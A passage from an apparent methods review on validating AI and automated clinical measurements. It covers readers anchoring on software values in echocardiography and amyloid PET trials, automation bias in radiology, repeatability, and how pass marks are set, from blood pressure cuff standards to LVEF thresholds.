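
correction = (1 − *w*) × (independent judgement − first value)

In the example, *w* is one half, so the correction is half the real disagreement. If *w* is 1, the reader accepts every value and the software appears perfect.

Moving towards the automated value can reduce a reader's error. Suppose readers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the software's have one of 3, and the errors are independent. The error of a plain average of the two then has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which falls to 2.6 if the software's value is given about three quarters of the weight. A reader who moves a long way towards a good automated value may therefore be helping the patient. *Over-reliance* means giving the value more weight than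 its accuracy justifies, and it does the most harm on scans where the software is badly wrong. A low rate of corrections could reflect either justified reliance or over-reliance.

### The EchoNet trial

The first blinded, randomised trial of AI in heart ultrasound appeared in 2023. It tested EchoNet, a program that outlines the left ventricle and calculates LVEF, on stored scans from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Developers had trained the program on 144,184 videos from Stanford and none from Cedars-Sinai.

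The investigators excluded 274 of the trial's 3,769 scans because sonographers could not trace the ventricle in them. They randomly assigned the remaining 3,495 scans, from 3,035 patients, to begin with either the software's tracing or a sonographer's. One of ten cardiologists then viewed the full scan with that tracing on it, adjusted the outline if necessary, and set the final LVEF without knowing whether the software or a sonographer had made the initial tracing. The investigators counted a change in LVEF of more than 5 points as substantial. They also compared each final value with the one a cardiologist had recorded when the patient was scanned in 2019.

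| | Software first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist made any change | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist made a substantial change | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Mean change from first to final value | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Mean distance from final value to the 2019 reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
| Final value more than 5 points from the 2019 reading | 50.1% | 54.5% |

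The trial's plan required the software to be no more than 5 percentage points worse than the sonographers on substantial changes. It was 10.4 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 to 13.2.

The two rows of mean distances show how strong the anchoring probably was. Final values lay 6 to 7 points from the 2019 reading, which the cardiologist had not seen, but only 3 to 4 points from the first value, which was on the screen. If an independent judgement would have differed from the first value about as much as from the 2019 reading, the cardiologists moved about half as far from the first value as they would have without seeing it, so *w* is about one half in both groups.

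This estimate is probably too high. The first tracing and the final value came from the same heartbeat and views, but the 2019 reading may have come from different ones, which would add to its difference from the final value even without anchoring. The trial also had no group of cardiologists who started from a blank scan, so it could not measure the effect directly. Still, its investigators pointed to the gap as a sign of anchoring, and a difference in heartbeats seems unlikely to explain all of it.

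Cardiologists who don't know where the first value came from can still anchor on it, but their opinion of software is less likely to affect how much. The investigators blinded the trial so that clinicians' attitudes towards AI wouldn't affect the results, according to *Proving AI in the Clinic*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A cardiologist who distrusts software might correct it more often than one who is enthusiastic about it. The blinding mostly worked. When asked where each first value had come from, the cardiologists were unsure about 43% of the scans and right about 57% of the rest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. To keep the two kinds of tracing alike, the investigators had the software outline only one heartbeat, although it could have outlined all of them, so the trial may understate what the software can do.

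A program can receive fewer corrections without being more accurate. Cardiologists may correct a neat, plausible outline less often than a shaky one that gives a better value. If a program's values stay near the average, they will seldom differ enough from what the cardiologist expects to prompt a change of more than 5 points. In a foreshortened view, the cardiologist has no reason to change an outline that fits the image, even though the value may be wrong.

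The comparison with the 2019 readings is better evidence, because nobody in the trial had seen them. The final values were about 0.9 points closer to those readings when the initial value came from the software. This suggests that the software's values were closer than the sonographers' to what another cardiologist would record. But the comparison still measures agreement with a person, so it cannot reveal shared errors.

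The trial also excluded 274 untraceable scans, 7% of the total, so it cannot show whether the software would have given sensible values for them or meaningless ones without warning. A clinic still has to decide what to do with such patients. All the patients came from one hospital. The sonographers traced scans that other people had recorded, which may have put them at a disadvantage, since normally the person tracing the heart has just examined the patient.

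The software saved time mainly for the sonographers, who no longer had to trace the heart. Tracing had taken them a median of 119 seconds. The cardiologists saved an average of 8 seconds.

### Trials in working clinics

The EchoNet trial used old scans and one measurement. *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial called AI-ECHO, which tested a different program, Us2.ai, in a Tokyo hospital. Each morning a computer decided whether the sonographer in one booth would use the software. Four sonographers examined 585 patients over 38 days, half of them with the software. On those days the software measured each scan within about two minutes, and the sonographer checked the results and redid any that looked wrong.

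| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per examination | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Examinations per day | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| Measurements per examination | 85 | 25 |
| Mental fatigue score | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Images rated excellent | 41% | 31% |

The faster examinations explain only part of the rise in the number done each day. Saving 1.3 minutes on each of 14 patients frees about 18 minutes, enough for one or two more examinations, but the sonographers did 2.6 more. They spent about 217 minutes a day on examinations with the software and 202 without it, so they must also have had less time between patients. They knew whether they were using the software that day, which could have affected their pace, their fatigue scores and perhaps the care they took over the images.

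Sakamoto and colleagues also report that staff accepted the software's values without significant modification in over 90% of cases for nearly every measurement, and that the ICC between the software's values and the final ones was above 0.8 for every measurement. The objection above applies to these figures too, because the final values began as the software's own and each one left unchanged counts as perfect agreement. The lowest acceptance rate, 71%, was for the width of the contracted ventricle. The software may be least accurate on this measurement, or its errors there may just be the easiest to see.

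The experts who signed the reports were not supposed to know which ones came from days when the software was used. But reports from those days usually included strain values and reports from other days never did, so an attentive expert could have told them apart unless someone hid the values. The patients were having screening examinations and mostly had normal hearts, so the trial provides little evidence about difficult cases. Two of the study's authors work for the software's Japanese distributor.

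*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) reviews this and other recent trials. In one, a program that recognised views and made measurements cut active scanning time for healthy volunteers from 18 minutes to 13.4 and the number of keystrokes by more than half. In another, non-specialists at the bedside changed a patient's care after 32% of scans with AI and 20% without. However, they knew when they were using AI, and a change in care is not always an improvement. Heo and colleagues conclude that the expert's job is shifting from measuring to verifying, and identify automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, as a risk in busy clinics.

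### AI ECHO INSIGHT

In November 2026 investigators at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, presented a trial that extends the EchoNet design from one number to a whole report. Kaiser Permanente says the aim is to save staff time while preserving accuracy. According to a copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025), the software, a sonographer or a cardiologist would draft a report for each of 1,200 stored scans, and a cardiologist who did not know the source of the draft would write the final report.

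The registered main outcome is "accuracy", defined as the share of drafts that the final cardiologist did not substantially change. A draft that misled the cardiologist would therefore count as accurate.

O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the software's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists could not tell the software's drafts from the human ones.

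The rate of changes is high because the trial examined 15 items and counted even a one-grade difference in a leaking valve. If the items were independent and each had a 4.5% chance of changing, half of all reports would contain a substantial change. In fact, some items were more likely to change than others, and the total does not show which ones did. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved, told O'Sullivan's source, *Medical News Today*, that the software did better on the heart's pumping function but worse on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Underestimating that narrowing could delay a valve replacement, whereas many of the other changes would matter much less.

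The 49.7% figure also combines results for sonographers and cardiologists. The software's drafts did about as well as the sonographers' but not as well as the cardiologists'. Tadwalkar considers the sonographers the more relevant comparison, since they prepare most drafts in practice.

The main reported saving was from 8.5 minutes to 4.6, but the 8.5 minutes is an estimate of how long a cardiologist would take to write a report from scratch. Cardiologists spent 274 seconds on a draft from the software and 282 on one from a sonographer, a saving of 8 seconds, the same as in the EchoNet trial. The larger saving would again be in the sonographer's time.

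The software-assisted reports also agreed more closely with the patients' original reports but, as Tadwalkar points out, nobody knows whether the original reports were right. The plan includes a further comparison with a consensus of the trial's final reports, but cardiologists wrote all of the final reports after seeing a draft, so the consensus will not be independent either.

Two other trials have yet to report. One is meant to compare the software's measurements of the heart's walls and width with sonographers' in 4,000 scans at Cedars-Sinai, according to its entry on Syfrah (2023). It was not yet recruiting in February 2025. Its main outcomes are again the cardiologists' corrections, with earlier clinical reports as a secondary check. The other, at Columbia University in New York, began in April 2026 and aims to enrol 50 participants, according to Syfrah. It will test whether cardiologists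 are faster and more consistent when they see the software's analysis while they read. Anchoring would also make their readings more consistent, so an outside reference will be needed to tell whether greater consistency is an improvement.

### The Centiloid scale

The same question arises in brain imaging for Alzheimer's disease, in which a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain. Doctors can inject a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid and take a positron emission tomography (PET) scan. A trained reader then judges by eye whether the scan is positive or negative, while software supplies a number.

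Software instead divides the tracer signal in the brain's outer layer, the cortex, by the signal in a region that serves as a baseline, often the cerebellum. This ratio depends on the tracer and on the method of analysis, so researchers convert it to *Centiloids*:

Centiloids = 100 × (patient's ratio − amyloid-free ratio) ÷ (typical Alzheimer's ratio − amyloid-free ratio)

On the Centiloid scale, 0 corresponds to people who almost certainly have no amyloid and 100 to a typical patient with Alzheimer's disease. If those two groups had average ratios of 1.0 and 2.0, a patient with a ratio of 1.24 would be at 24 Centiloids.

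Amyloid PET, unlike most measurements in this field, can be checked against tissue, because some people who were scanned later had autopsies that showed how much amyloid their brains contained. *Quantification Supports Amyloid PET Visual Assessment of Challenging Cases* (Collij, Bischof and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The earliest detectable signal appears at about 12 Centiloids, and a cutoff of 21 to 24 best separates brains with little or no amyloid plaque from those with a moderate or large amount. Highly experienced readers judging by eye start calling scans positive at about 17 Centiloids, while the visual threshold in one routine clinic was 40.

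*Quantitative Brain Amyloid PET* (Jagust, Mattay and colleagues, 2024), the report of an FDA workshop, describes the scale's limits. Converting the ratio to Centiloids does not remove its errors. Repeat measurements of the ratio vary by about 5%, which in the example above is 0.06, or 6 Centiloids. Amyloid accumulates at 3 to 4 Centiloids a year, so two scans a year apart cannot reliably show whether one patient's amyloid has increased. The value can also depend on the software that calculates it.

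When that workshop met in 2022, the FDA had approved the three available tracers only for reading by eye, although European labels for at least two of them already mentioned quantification. In 2025 the FDA revised the US labels to allow quantification alongside the visual reading. New drugs that clear amyloid had made quantification more useful. In the main trial of donanemab, one of these drugs, doctors stopped treatment when one scan fell below 11 Centiloids or two in a row fell below 25, and no one could judge those thresholds by eye.

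### What readers did with the number

Collij and colleagues tested how seeing the Centiloid value affects readers' judgements, using scans from AMYPAD, a European study of patients at eight memory clinics. Across all 741 patients, the clinics' own readers agreed with a cutoff of 21 Centiloids on 92% of scans, leaving few scans on which seeing the value could help. The researchers therefore selected 85 difficult scans, where the local reader had disagreed with the cutoff or been unsure, and added 16 clear ones. Five other readers judged all 101 scans by eye and recorded their confidence. They then judged each scan again after seeing its Centiloid value and scores for separate brain regions.

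Kappa among the five readers rose from 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.74) to 0.74 (0.64 to 0.82). Percentage agreement rose from 65.3% to 73.3%, or from 66 to 74 of the 101 scans, presumably those on which all five gave the same answer. The paper's abstract calls the improvement significant, but its results section says it was not, because the intervals overlap. The same readers judged the same scans twice, so the two kappas rise and fall together from sample to sample, and a real change can exist even when their separate intervals overlap. Testing for one requires a confidence interval for the change itself, which the paper does not give.

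The gain in agreement, whatever its exact size, has two possible explanations. Seeing the automated value may have helped readers with different thresholds to adopt a similar one, which would be a real improvement. Or the five readers may have anchored on the value, moving towards it simply because they had seen it, as they would have even if it had been wrong. Their average confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, but anchoring would raise confidence as well. No one knows the true state of these patients' brains, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

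The readers do not seem to have simply followed the number. All five called one scan positive despite its low Centiloid value, and agreement between the majority verdict and the Centiloid cutoff rose only from 0.53 to 0.60. Readers said the Centiloid value supported their judgement in 70% of assessments and the regional scores did so in 49%, though in a few cases the regional scores confused them. Agreement improved mostly on scans above 30 Centiloids. Readers still often disagreed on scans between 10 and 30, where a second opinion would be most useful. Several of the researchers work for companies that make the tracers or the software.

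### When the automated value is wrong

In trials that use a working program, few of the automated values are seriously wrong, and nobody can be sure which ones. To study over-reliance directly, researchers deliberately show readers wrong values.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories while the screen showed a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

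Experience therefore gave some protection, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The effect may be smaller in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, no patient's care depended on the answers, and adjacent categories on the scale are easy to confuse. But clinic staff see long runs of correct values, probably much longer than ten, and no one tells them when the run has ended.

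A larger experiment suggests that experience is an unreliable guide to who benefits from AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays with and without AI. Assistance helped some and made others worse. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones, although many people had assumed they would. The AI's accuracy mattered a great deal, since wrong predictions lowered the radiologists' performance.

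The assumption that weaker readers gain the most from AI is easy to confirm by mistake. A radiologist's score without AI depends partly on luck. The lowest scorers have had worse luck than average, so they will tend to do better next time. If a study ranks readers by their unassisted scores and then uses the same scores to calculate improvement, the weakest readers will appear to gain the most even if the software does nothing.

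### How to design the comparison

The simplest remedy is to have readers record and lock their own value before the automated one appears. The AMYPAD readers did this, so the study could show how many judgements changed. It still needed a comparison group that looked at each scan twice without seeing the automated value, because a second look can also change a judgement. Recording independent values first would also have let the EchoNet trial measure how far the software's values were from those of a cardiologist who had not seen them.

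If readers assess scans both with and without the software, the order has to be random. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 100 scans unassisted and then another 100 with the software's results. In between, they were trained on the software and told the purpose of the study. Any difference between the two halves could come from the software, from practice or from knowing what the investigators hoped to find. Assigning half the readers to start with the software would balance the effect of practice. If readers see the same scans twice, a gap of several weeks helps them forget their first answers.

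Hiding the source of the first value from readers, as the EchoNet trial did, keeps their opinions about AI from affecting their judgement, but it doesn't stop them from anchoring on the value itself. The people who set the reference standard therefore must not see any value that the study is testing. Otherwise, they may anchor on it too and bias the reference standard, where the bias is harder to detect.

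Another way to keep the measurements independent is to have different people take them. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, sonographers worked in pairs, with one randomly assigned to scan with AI and the other to measure by hand. The automated values could not influence the manual measurements, though differences between the two sonographers add noise.

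Investigators can also measure how strongly the displayed value influences readers by varying it at random. Suppose they show an LVEF of 45% to half the readers of a scan and 55% to the other half. If the readers' final values average 48% and 53%, a 10-point difference on the screen has produced a 5-point difference in the result, so *w* is one half. Investigators do not need to know the true LVEF, but they have to show doctors false values, so the method is suitable only for stored scans whose readings will not affect anyone's treatment.

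## How close must two measurements be before either can guide a decision?

How closely readers and software must agree depends on what doctors will do with the measurement. If a patient's left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is 62%, an error of 8 points is unlikely to change the treatment. At 37%, the same error can change it, because guidelines use 35% as the threshold for considering an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a lethal rhythm.

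A clinic can work back from such a threshold to the precision it needs. Suppose it wants no more than 5% of patients whose true LVEF is 40% to get a reading of 35% or less. If errors are Normal, 5% of readings fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the true value, so the largest acceptable standard deviation is

(40 − 35) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 3.0 points

If a reader and a program each had independent errors of that size, their differences would have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the limits of agreement would be about ±8.4 points. Wider limits mean at least one of the two is too imprecise for this clinic, but narrower limits do not prove that both are precise enough, because any error they share cancels out when one measurement is subtracted from the other.

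### Ejection fraction at the 35% threshold

*Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function* (Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 studies, with 17,984 participants, that measured LVEF, strain (how far the heart muscle shortens with each beat) or both. The table gives the pooled ICCs for ordinary two-dimensional scans.

| Comparison | LVEF | Strain |
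|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| One clinician, twice | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Software and clinician | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Software, twice | 0.92 (one study) | 0.81 |

By these figures, software agrees with a clinician about as well as a second clinician does. But for LVEF, the limits of agreement between software and clinicians ran from −13.4 to +12.7 points, more than 50% wider than the ±8.4 above. The ICC can stay high despite such wide limits when a study includes a wide mix of patients.

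The limits imply that the differences have a standard deviation of

(12.7 + 13.4) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 6.7 points

If a clinician reads 40% and the software has no bias, the software will read 35% or less whenever it falls at least 5 points below the clinician. That is 0.75 standard deviations, which happens about 23% of the time. The same calculation for other readings gives:

| Clinician's reading | Chance that the software reads 35% or less |
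|---|---|
| 36% | 44% |
| 38% | 33% |
| 40% | 23% |
| 45% | 7% |
| 50% | 1% |

These figures assume that the differences are normally distributed with the same spread at every LVEF, that the pooled limits apply to the program and hospital in question, and that there is no bias. Roberts and colleagues found an average bias of −1.4 points, which would raise the 23% to 30%. In single studies the bias ranged from −5.5 points, which would give 53%, to +4.5, which would give 8%. The large echocardiogram set described earlier, from *A deep learning-based pipeline for large-scale echocardiography data curation and measurements*, had a bias of −1.8 points and a standard deviation of 7.6, which give 34%.

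The chance also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where most hearts are normal, a clinician's reading of 40% is more often too low than too high, so the software's value will tend to be above 40%. If the average LVEF there is 55% and the correlation between software and clinician is 0.85, the chance of a software reading of 35% or less drops to about 13%. The 23% figure applies to a heart failure clinic with an average LVEF near 40%.

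These figures don't show which of the two measurements is wrong. If their errors are independent and equally large, each error has a standard deviation of 4.7 points (6.7 ÷ √2), and either measurement is equally likely to be the closer one to the true LVEF. Judging by the ICCs, two clinicians' measurements would probably fall on opposite sides of the threshold about as often as these two do, although the pooled figures come from different sets of studies.

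### Three-dimensional scans and strain

Three-dimensional scans, which remove the need to guess the heart's shape from flat slices, may narrow the limits only slightly. Roberts and colleagues found limits of −11.3 to +12.6 points, which would lower the 23% to 21%. Even this small gain is uncertain, because just three of the studies used three-dimensional scans and the confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −15.6 to −7.0.

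The limits for strain were −4.3 to +2.3 points, and Roberts and colleagues conclude that strain is the best measurement for clinics to automate first. The limits are narrow partly because strain has a shorter scale. It is about 20% in a healthy heart and seldom higher than the low twenties, so 3 points is a large difference. Despite the narrow limits, the ICC between software and clinicians was lower for strain than for LVEF.

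Roberts and colleagues also write that automated strain measurement outperforms clinicians, whose measurements differed from one another by 5.4% to 8.6% in earlier research. Those percentages appear to be relative to the strain value, while the limits are in points. The average difference between software and clinicians was 1.3 points out of 20, or 6.6% in relative terms, which is within the range of differences between clinicians.

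Their claim that automated three-dimensional LVEF is at least as reproducible as clinicians' estimates is even weaker. No study reported an ICC for it, and limits of agreement between software and clinicians do not measure how consistently the software reproduces its own values.

Roberts and colleagues urge caution for other reasons. The share of variation between studies that chance did not explain ranged from 45% to 100%, so the pooled limits may not describe any particular program. Some studies did not make clear how experienced their clinicians were, and some clinicians estimated LVEF by eye instead of tracing the chamber. Many developers had built their programs on scans from one hospital and one make of machine.

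### The smallest change that exceeds the noise

Doctors often care less about a single value than about whether it has changed. Some cancer drugs, including anthracyclines and trastuzumab, can damage the heart, so patients have repeat scans during treatment. Two measurements of an unchanged heart will still differ. If repeated measurements of one patient have a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, and 95% of such differences will be smaller than

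repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × *σ* ≈ 2.77 × *σ*

Researchers call the same quantity the minimal detectable change when it is used in follow-up. It must include every source of variation that will affect measurements in the clinic, so if a different sonographer may do the second scan, *σ* must come from a study in which different sonographers did the repeat scans.

Sæbø, Pettersen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time guidance and automated measurements using deep learning to improve echocardiographic assessment*, studied 46 patients in Norway, 24 of whom had breast cancer. Each patient had four scans in a row. One sonographer and one cardiologist used live guidance and automated measurement, while another pair worked by hand. The minimal detectable change in strain was 2.0 points with the software and 2.9 without it.

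Cardiologists commonly treat a relative fall of more than 15% in strain as a warning of heart damage. For a patient who starts at 20%, that is a fall of 3 points, to 17%. If strain really falls by 3 points, the measured fall will exceed the minimal detectable change about 84% of the time with the software and 53% by hand. A patient who starts at 16% reaches the warning level after a fall of 2.4 points, which is less than the manual method can reliably distinguish from noise.

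The coefficient limits false alarms but not missed changes, so a measured change below it may still be real. The coefficient also applies only when the clinic uses the same method both times. In the study of 47 patients by Pettersen and colleagues, automated LVEFs averaged 2 to 6 points lower than manual ones from the same recordings. A patient with a manual value before chemotherapy and an automated one afterwards could seem to have lost several points even if their heart function had not changed.

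### Scanning the patient again

Software normally gives the same value each time it analyses a stored recording, but the value can change with a new recording. Pettersen and colleagues measured this change by comparing scans that the three operators made in turn while the patient stayed on the bench. The table gives the average coefficient of variation between a sonographer and a cardiologist, which is the standard deviation of their two values divided by the mean.

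| Measurement | By hand | Automated, with live guidance for the sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| Volume when full | 15% | 6% |
| Volume when emptied | 19% | 10% |
| Strain | 11% | 7% |
| LVEF | 9% | 8% |

The software roughly halved the variation in volumes, but the small difference in LVEF variation could easily be due to chance. Sæbø and colleagues found the same pattern, probably because people differ mainly in how tightly they trace, which changes both volumes but largely cancels out in LVEF.

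The automated measuring improved agreement between measurements. Live guidance reduced foreshortening from 2.1 mm to 0.5 mm but had no detectable effect on agreement. All the operators were experienced, and beginners might benefit more from the guidance.

Pettersen and colleagues also reported how consistent the software was from beat to beat and from one operator's recording to another's. The ICC was above 0.95 between beats, but for LVEF it was only 0.77 to 0.82 between operators. An ICC can be converted into points with

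*σ* = standard deviation across patients × √(1 − ICC)

The automated LVEFs had a standard deviation across patients of about 9.5 points. With that spread, an ICC of 0.95 gives a repeatability coefficient of about 6 points, and an ICC of 0.82 gives about 11. Because the sample had only 47 patients, the 11-point figure could be as low as 8 or as high as 15. A 10-point fall in LVEF would worry most cardiologists, but it may be no larger than the measurement error between two scans on the same afternoon.

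A small coefficient can also mislead. A program that reported 50% for everyone would have a coefficient of zero and detect nothing. In this study, the manual LVEFs had a standard deviation across patients of 12 to 14 points, compared with 9 to 10 for the automated ones. Manual error accounts for some of the extra spread, but probably not all of it. Pettersen and colleagues list a pull towards the average as one possible cause of differences between automated and manual values. If the software compresses the scale, it shrinks real changes as well as noise, and repeat scans on the same day cannot show by how much.

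### Ways of setting a pass mark

Tests of interchangeability use the variation among readers as the standard, so the threshold for passing isn't based on how large a difference would change treatment. Readers who agree closely may still differ by enough to affect a decision, while for some other quantities even wide disagreement may hardly matter.

Another approach starts from biological variation, the natural fluctuation in a person whose health is stable. Clinical laboratories often require a test's own error to be no more than half of that fluctuation. Because variances add, an error at that limit raises the total variation by only about 12% (√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12). The limit works well for monitoring, because a more precise instrument would hardly make a real change easier to see. It is harder to apply to scans, where separating the patient's fluctuation from the measurement's error takes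 many repeat examinations. It also doesn't account for how close patients are to a treatment threshold.

A pass mark based on harm takes that into account. If a clinic's patients are spread evenly around a threshold, the number who land on the wrong side is about

0.8 × standard deviation of the error × patients per point

A method with an error of 4.7 points would misclassify about 75 patients if the clinic had 20 patients at each point of LVEF near 35%, and about 19 if it had five. The clinic then has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary defibrillator, which exposes a patient to needless surgery, against that of a missed one, which may leave a patient unprotected from sudden death. This approach fits the decision best, but it requires facts about the clinic's patients and a value judgement, so different clinics could set different pass marks for the same software.

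A fixed margin avoids those disputes because everyone can see it in advance and manufacturers can't adjust it after the results arrive. Examples include the 0.1 in kappa for the liver software and the 5-point change that counted as substantial in the EchoNet trial. The danger is that a round number stays in use because it is familiar. A margin is easier to defend if the people who set it state which errors they consider tolerable and derive it from them, as happened with blood pressure.

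### Automatic cuffs and two trained listeners

To measure blood pressure by hand, a trained person inflates a cuff around the arm, deflates it slowly and listens through a stethoscope for the sounds of returning blood. Automatic cuffs estimate the same pressures without anyone listening. *Beyond the Cuff*, a 2026 review, describes ISO 81060-2 as the universal standard for validating these devices. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Non-invasive Sphygmomanometers* (2021) reproduces the 2018 edition of that standard unchanged.

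The test needs at least 85 people and 255 valid pairs of readings, normally three pairs per person. Two observers listen at the same time through a double stethoscope, and neither can see the other's readings or the device's. If the observers' two readings differ by more than 4 mmHg, the investigators discard them. Otherwise they average the two. Blood pressure shifts from minute to minute, so when the device and the observers take turns on one arm, the investigators compare each device reading with the average of the observers' readings just before and just after it.

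To pass, the device must have a mean difference from the listeners of no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, with a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg. The standard deviation of each person's average difference must also be no more than 6.95 mmHg if the mean difference is zero, or 4.79 mmHg if the mean difference is 5 mmHg.

*Credence of device acceptability* (Lowe, Yu and Chandel, 2025) explains where these limits come from. An earlier American standard was based on the judgement that an error of up to 10 mmHg is tolerable and that at least 85% of errors should fall within that range. The original limits did not guarantee this. If errors are Normal, a device with a mean error of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg keeps only 70% of them within 10 mmHg. The stricter limit brings the share back to 85% at any permitted mean. Because the sample is only 85 people, the standard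 allows for a true share that may be as low as 78%. The sample size was set by an American committee in 1987.

The committees behind the standard also tested trained listeners as they would a device. Using data from a study of 120 people, they compared the listeners' middle reading with the average of the readings before and after it. The standard deviation of the differences was 4.7 mmHg for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. The limit of 8 mmHg therefore allows a machine about 1.7 times as much scatter as trained listeners.

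The same reasoning applies to LVEF. With a standard deviation of 6.7 points and no bias, 86% of the differences between software and clinician are within 10 points, but only 54% are within 5. The software would meet an 85% rule if cardiologists considered a 10-point error tolerable, but would fall far short if they chose 5. A 10-point tolerance seems too generous near a treatment threshold.

A pass applies only to the kind of people the device was tested on. The standard requires a spread of high and low pressures. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, an early study of a cuffless device reported errors within the limits of 5 and 8, but its small sample and narrow range of pressures gave much less confidence that the device would pass a full test. Manufacturers must test devices meant for pregnant women on at least 45 more people, because most automatic cuffs seem to underestimate pressure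 in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The test normally excludes readings taken during an irregular heart rhythm, for which no accepted reference method exists. ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2024) is the standard's second amendment, and a new edition is in draft.

### Is matching the readers too low a bar?

Trained listeners usually agree closely about blood pressure, and the 4 mmHg rule removes the readings on which they don't. Readers of heart scans and biopsies agree much less, so software can match them and still perform poorly. If a reader's errors have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the reader will measure 14% of patients with a true LVEF of 40% at 35% or below, and so will software that is only as good as the reader. That is nearly three times the share that the clinic in the first example would accept.

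The reply is that the patient will be measured anyway. If the alternative is one reader with an error of 4.7 points, rejecting equally accurate software doesn't spare the patient an error of that size, and the software may be faster and cheaper. The threshold also reflects human error, because the trials that established who benefits from a defibrillator enrolled patients by their measured rather than true LVEF. A more precise method would select a slightly different group, for whom the evidence is less direct.

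This reply is convincing when software replaces a single reader and makes similar errors. It fails if the hospital now uses a panel, as many trials of liver drugs do. It is also weaker when the software's errors are systematic, because the program will repeat a mistake on every similar scan in every hospital that uses it, whereas different readers make different mistakes, which a colleague may catch.

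Showing that an automated method matches the readers can therefore justify substituting it for them, but it does not show that either is precise enough for the decision. If neither is, more measurements are needed. Averaging two separate recordings at each visit would reduce the repeatability coefficient for automated LVEF from about 11 points to 8, provided the errors in the two recordings are independent.

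## When can a clinic rely on the automated value?

A published comparison describes one version of a program, tested on one set of patients and images. A clinic that buys the program will usually have different patients and scanners and a newer version, so the published bias and limits of agreement may not hold there.

### Why good results may not carry over

The mix of patients alone can change the average bias. Suppose a program overestimates LVEF by 4 points in weak hearts and underestimates it by 1 point in normal ones. In a study where one heart in five is weak, these errors cancel and the average bias is zero. In a heart failure clinic where four in five are weak, the same program will overestimate LVEF by 3 points on average.

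Published results also leave out patients whom the software or the reader could not measure. If a study excluded 7% of patients, and 90% of the automated values for the rest were within 10 points of the reader's, only 84% of all patients got a value that close. A clinic still has to treat patients like those excluded, and the software may produce a number for them without warning.

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), warns that subtle differences between scanning techniques can bias a program's results. It advises hospitals to test a program's accuracy on their own patients before using it and to watch for drift afterwards.

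### Three programs, one set of heart scans

Hadler, Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing*, ran two commercial programs, cvi42 and Medis Suite, and a Siemens research application on the same 346 heart MRI scans. An expert outlined the heart by hand, a senior cardiologist reviewed the outlines, and nobody corrected the programs' output. Across nine measurements, the correlations between program and expert ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The table gives the average difference from the expert for five of the nine.

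| Measurement | cvi42 | Medis | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, full (ml) | +0.5 | +1.4 | −7.8 |
| Left ventricle, emptied (ml) | +0.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| LVEF (points) | −0.3 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Left ventricular muscle (g) | +9.4 | +6.0 | −1.6 |
| Right ventricle, volume pumped per beat (ml) | +5.6 | −2.4 | −6.6 |

If a hospital switched from cvi42 to the Siemens program between two scans of an unchanged heart, the heart would appear, on average, to have lost 11 g of muscle and to pump 12 ml less per beat from the right ventricle. Hadler and colleagues conclude that the programs are not interchangeable, meaning that their measurements differ systematically. They did not calculate the equivalence index described earlier.

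Much of the gap comes from deciding where the left ventricle ends. An MRI scan images the ventricle in slices about 7 mm thick, and at the base, near the valves, it is hard to tell whether a slice is still part of the ventricle. The Siemens program left out 40% of the slices that the expert had marked as the top of the left ventricle. The other programs left out fewer than 5%, but more often added a slice above the expert's. A slice with an area of 20 cm² holds about 14 ml, so leaving it out in 40% of patients would lower the average volume by nearly 6 ml, which is most of the 7.8 ml gap in the table.

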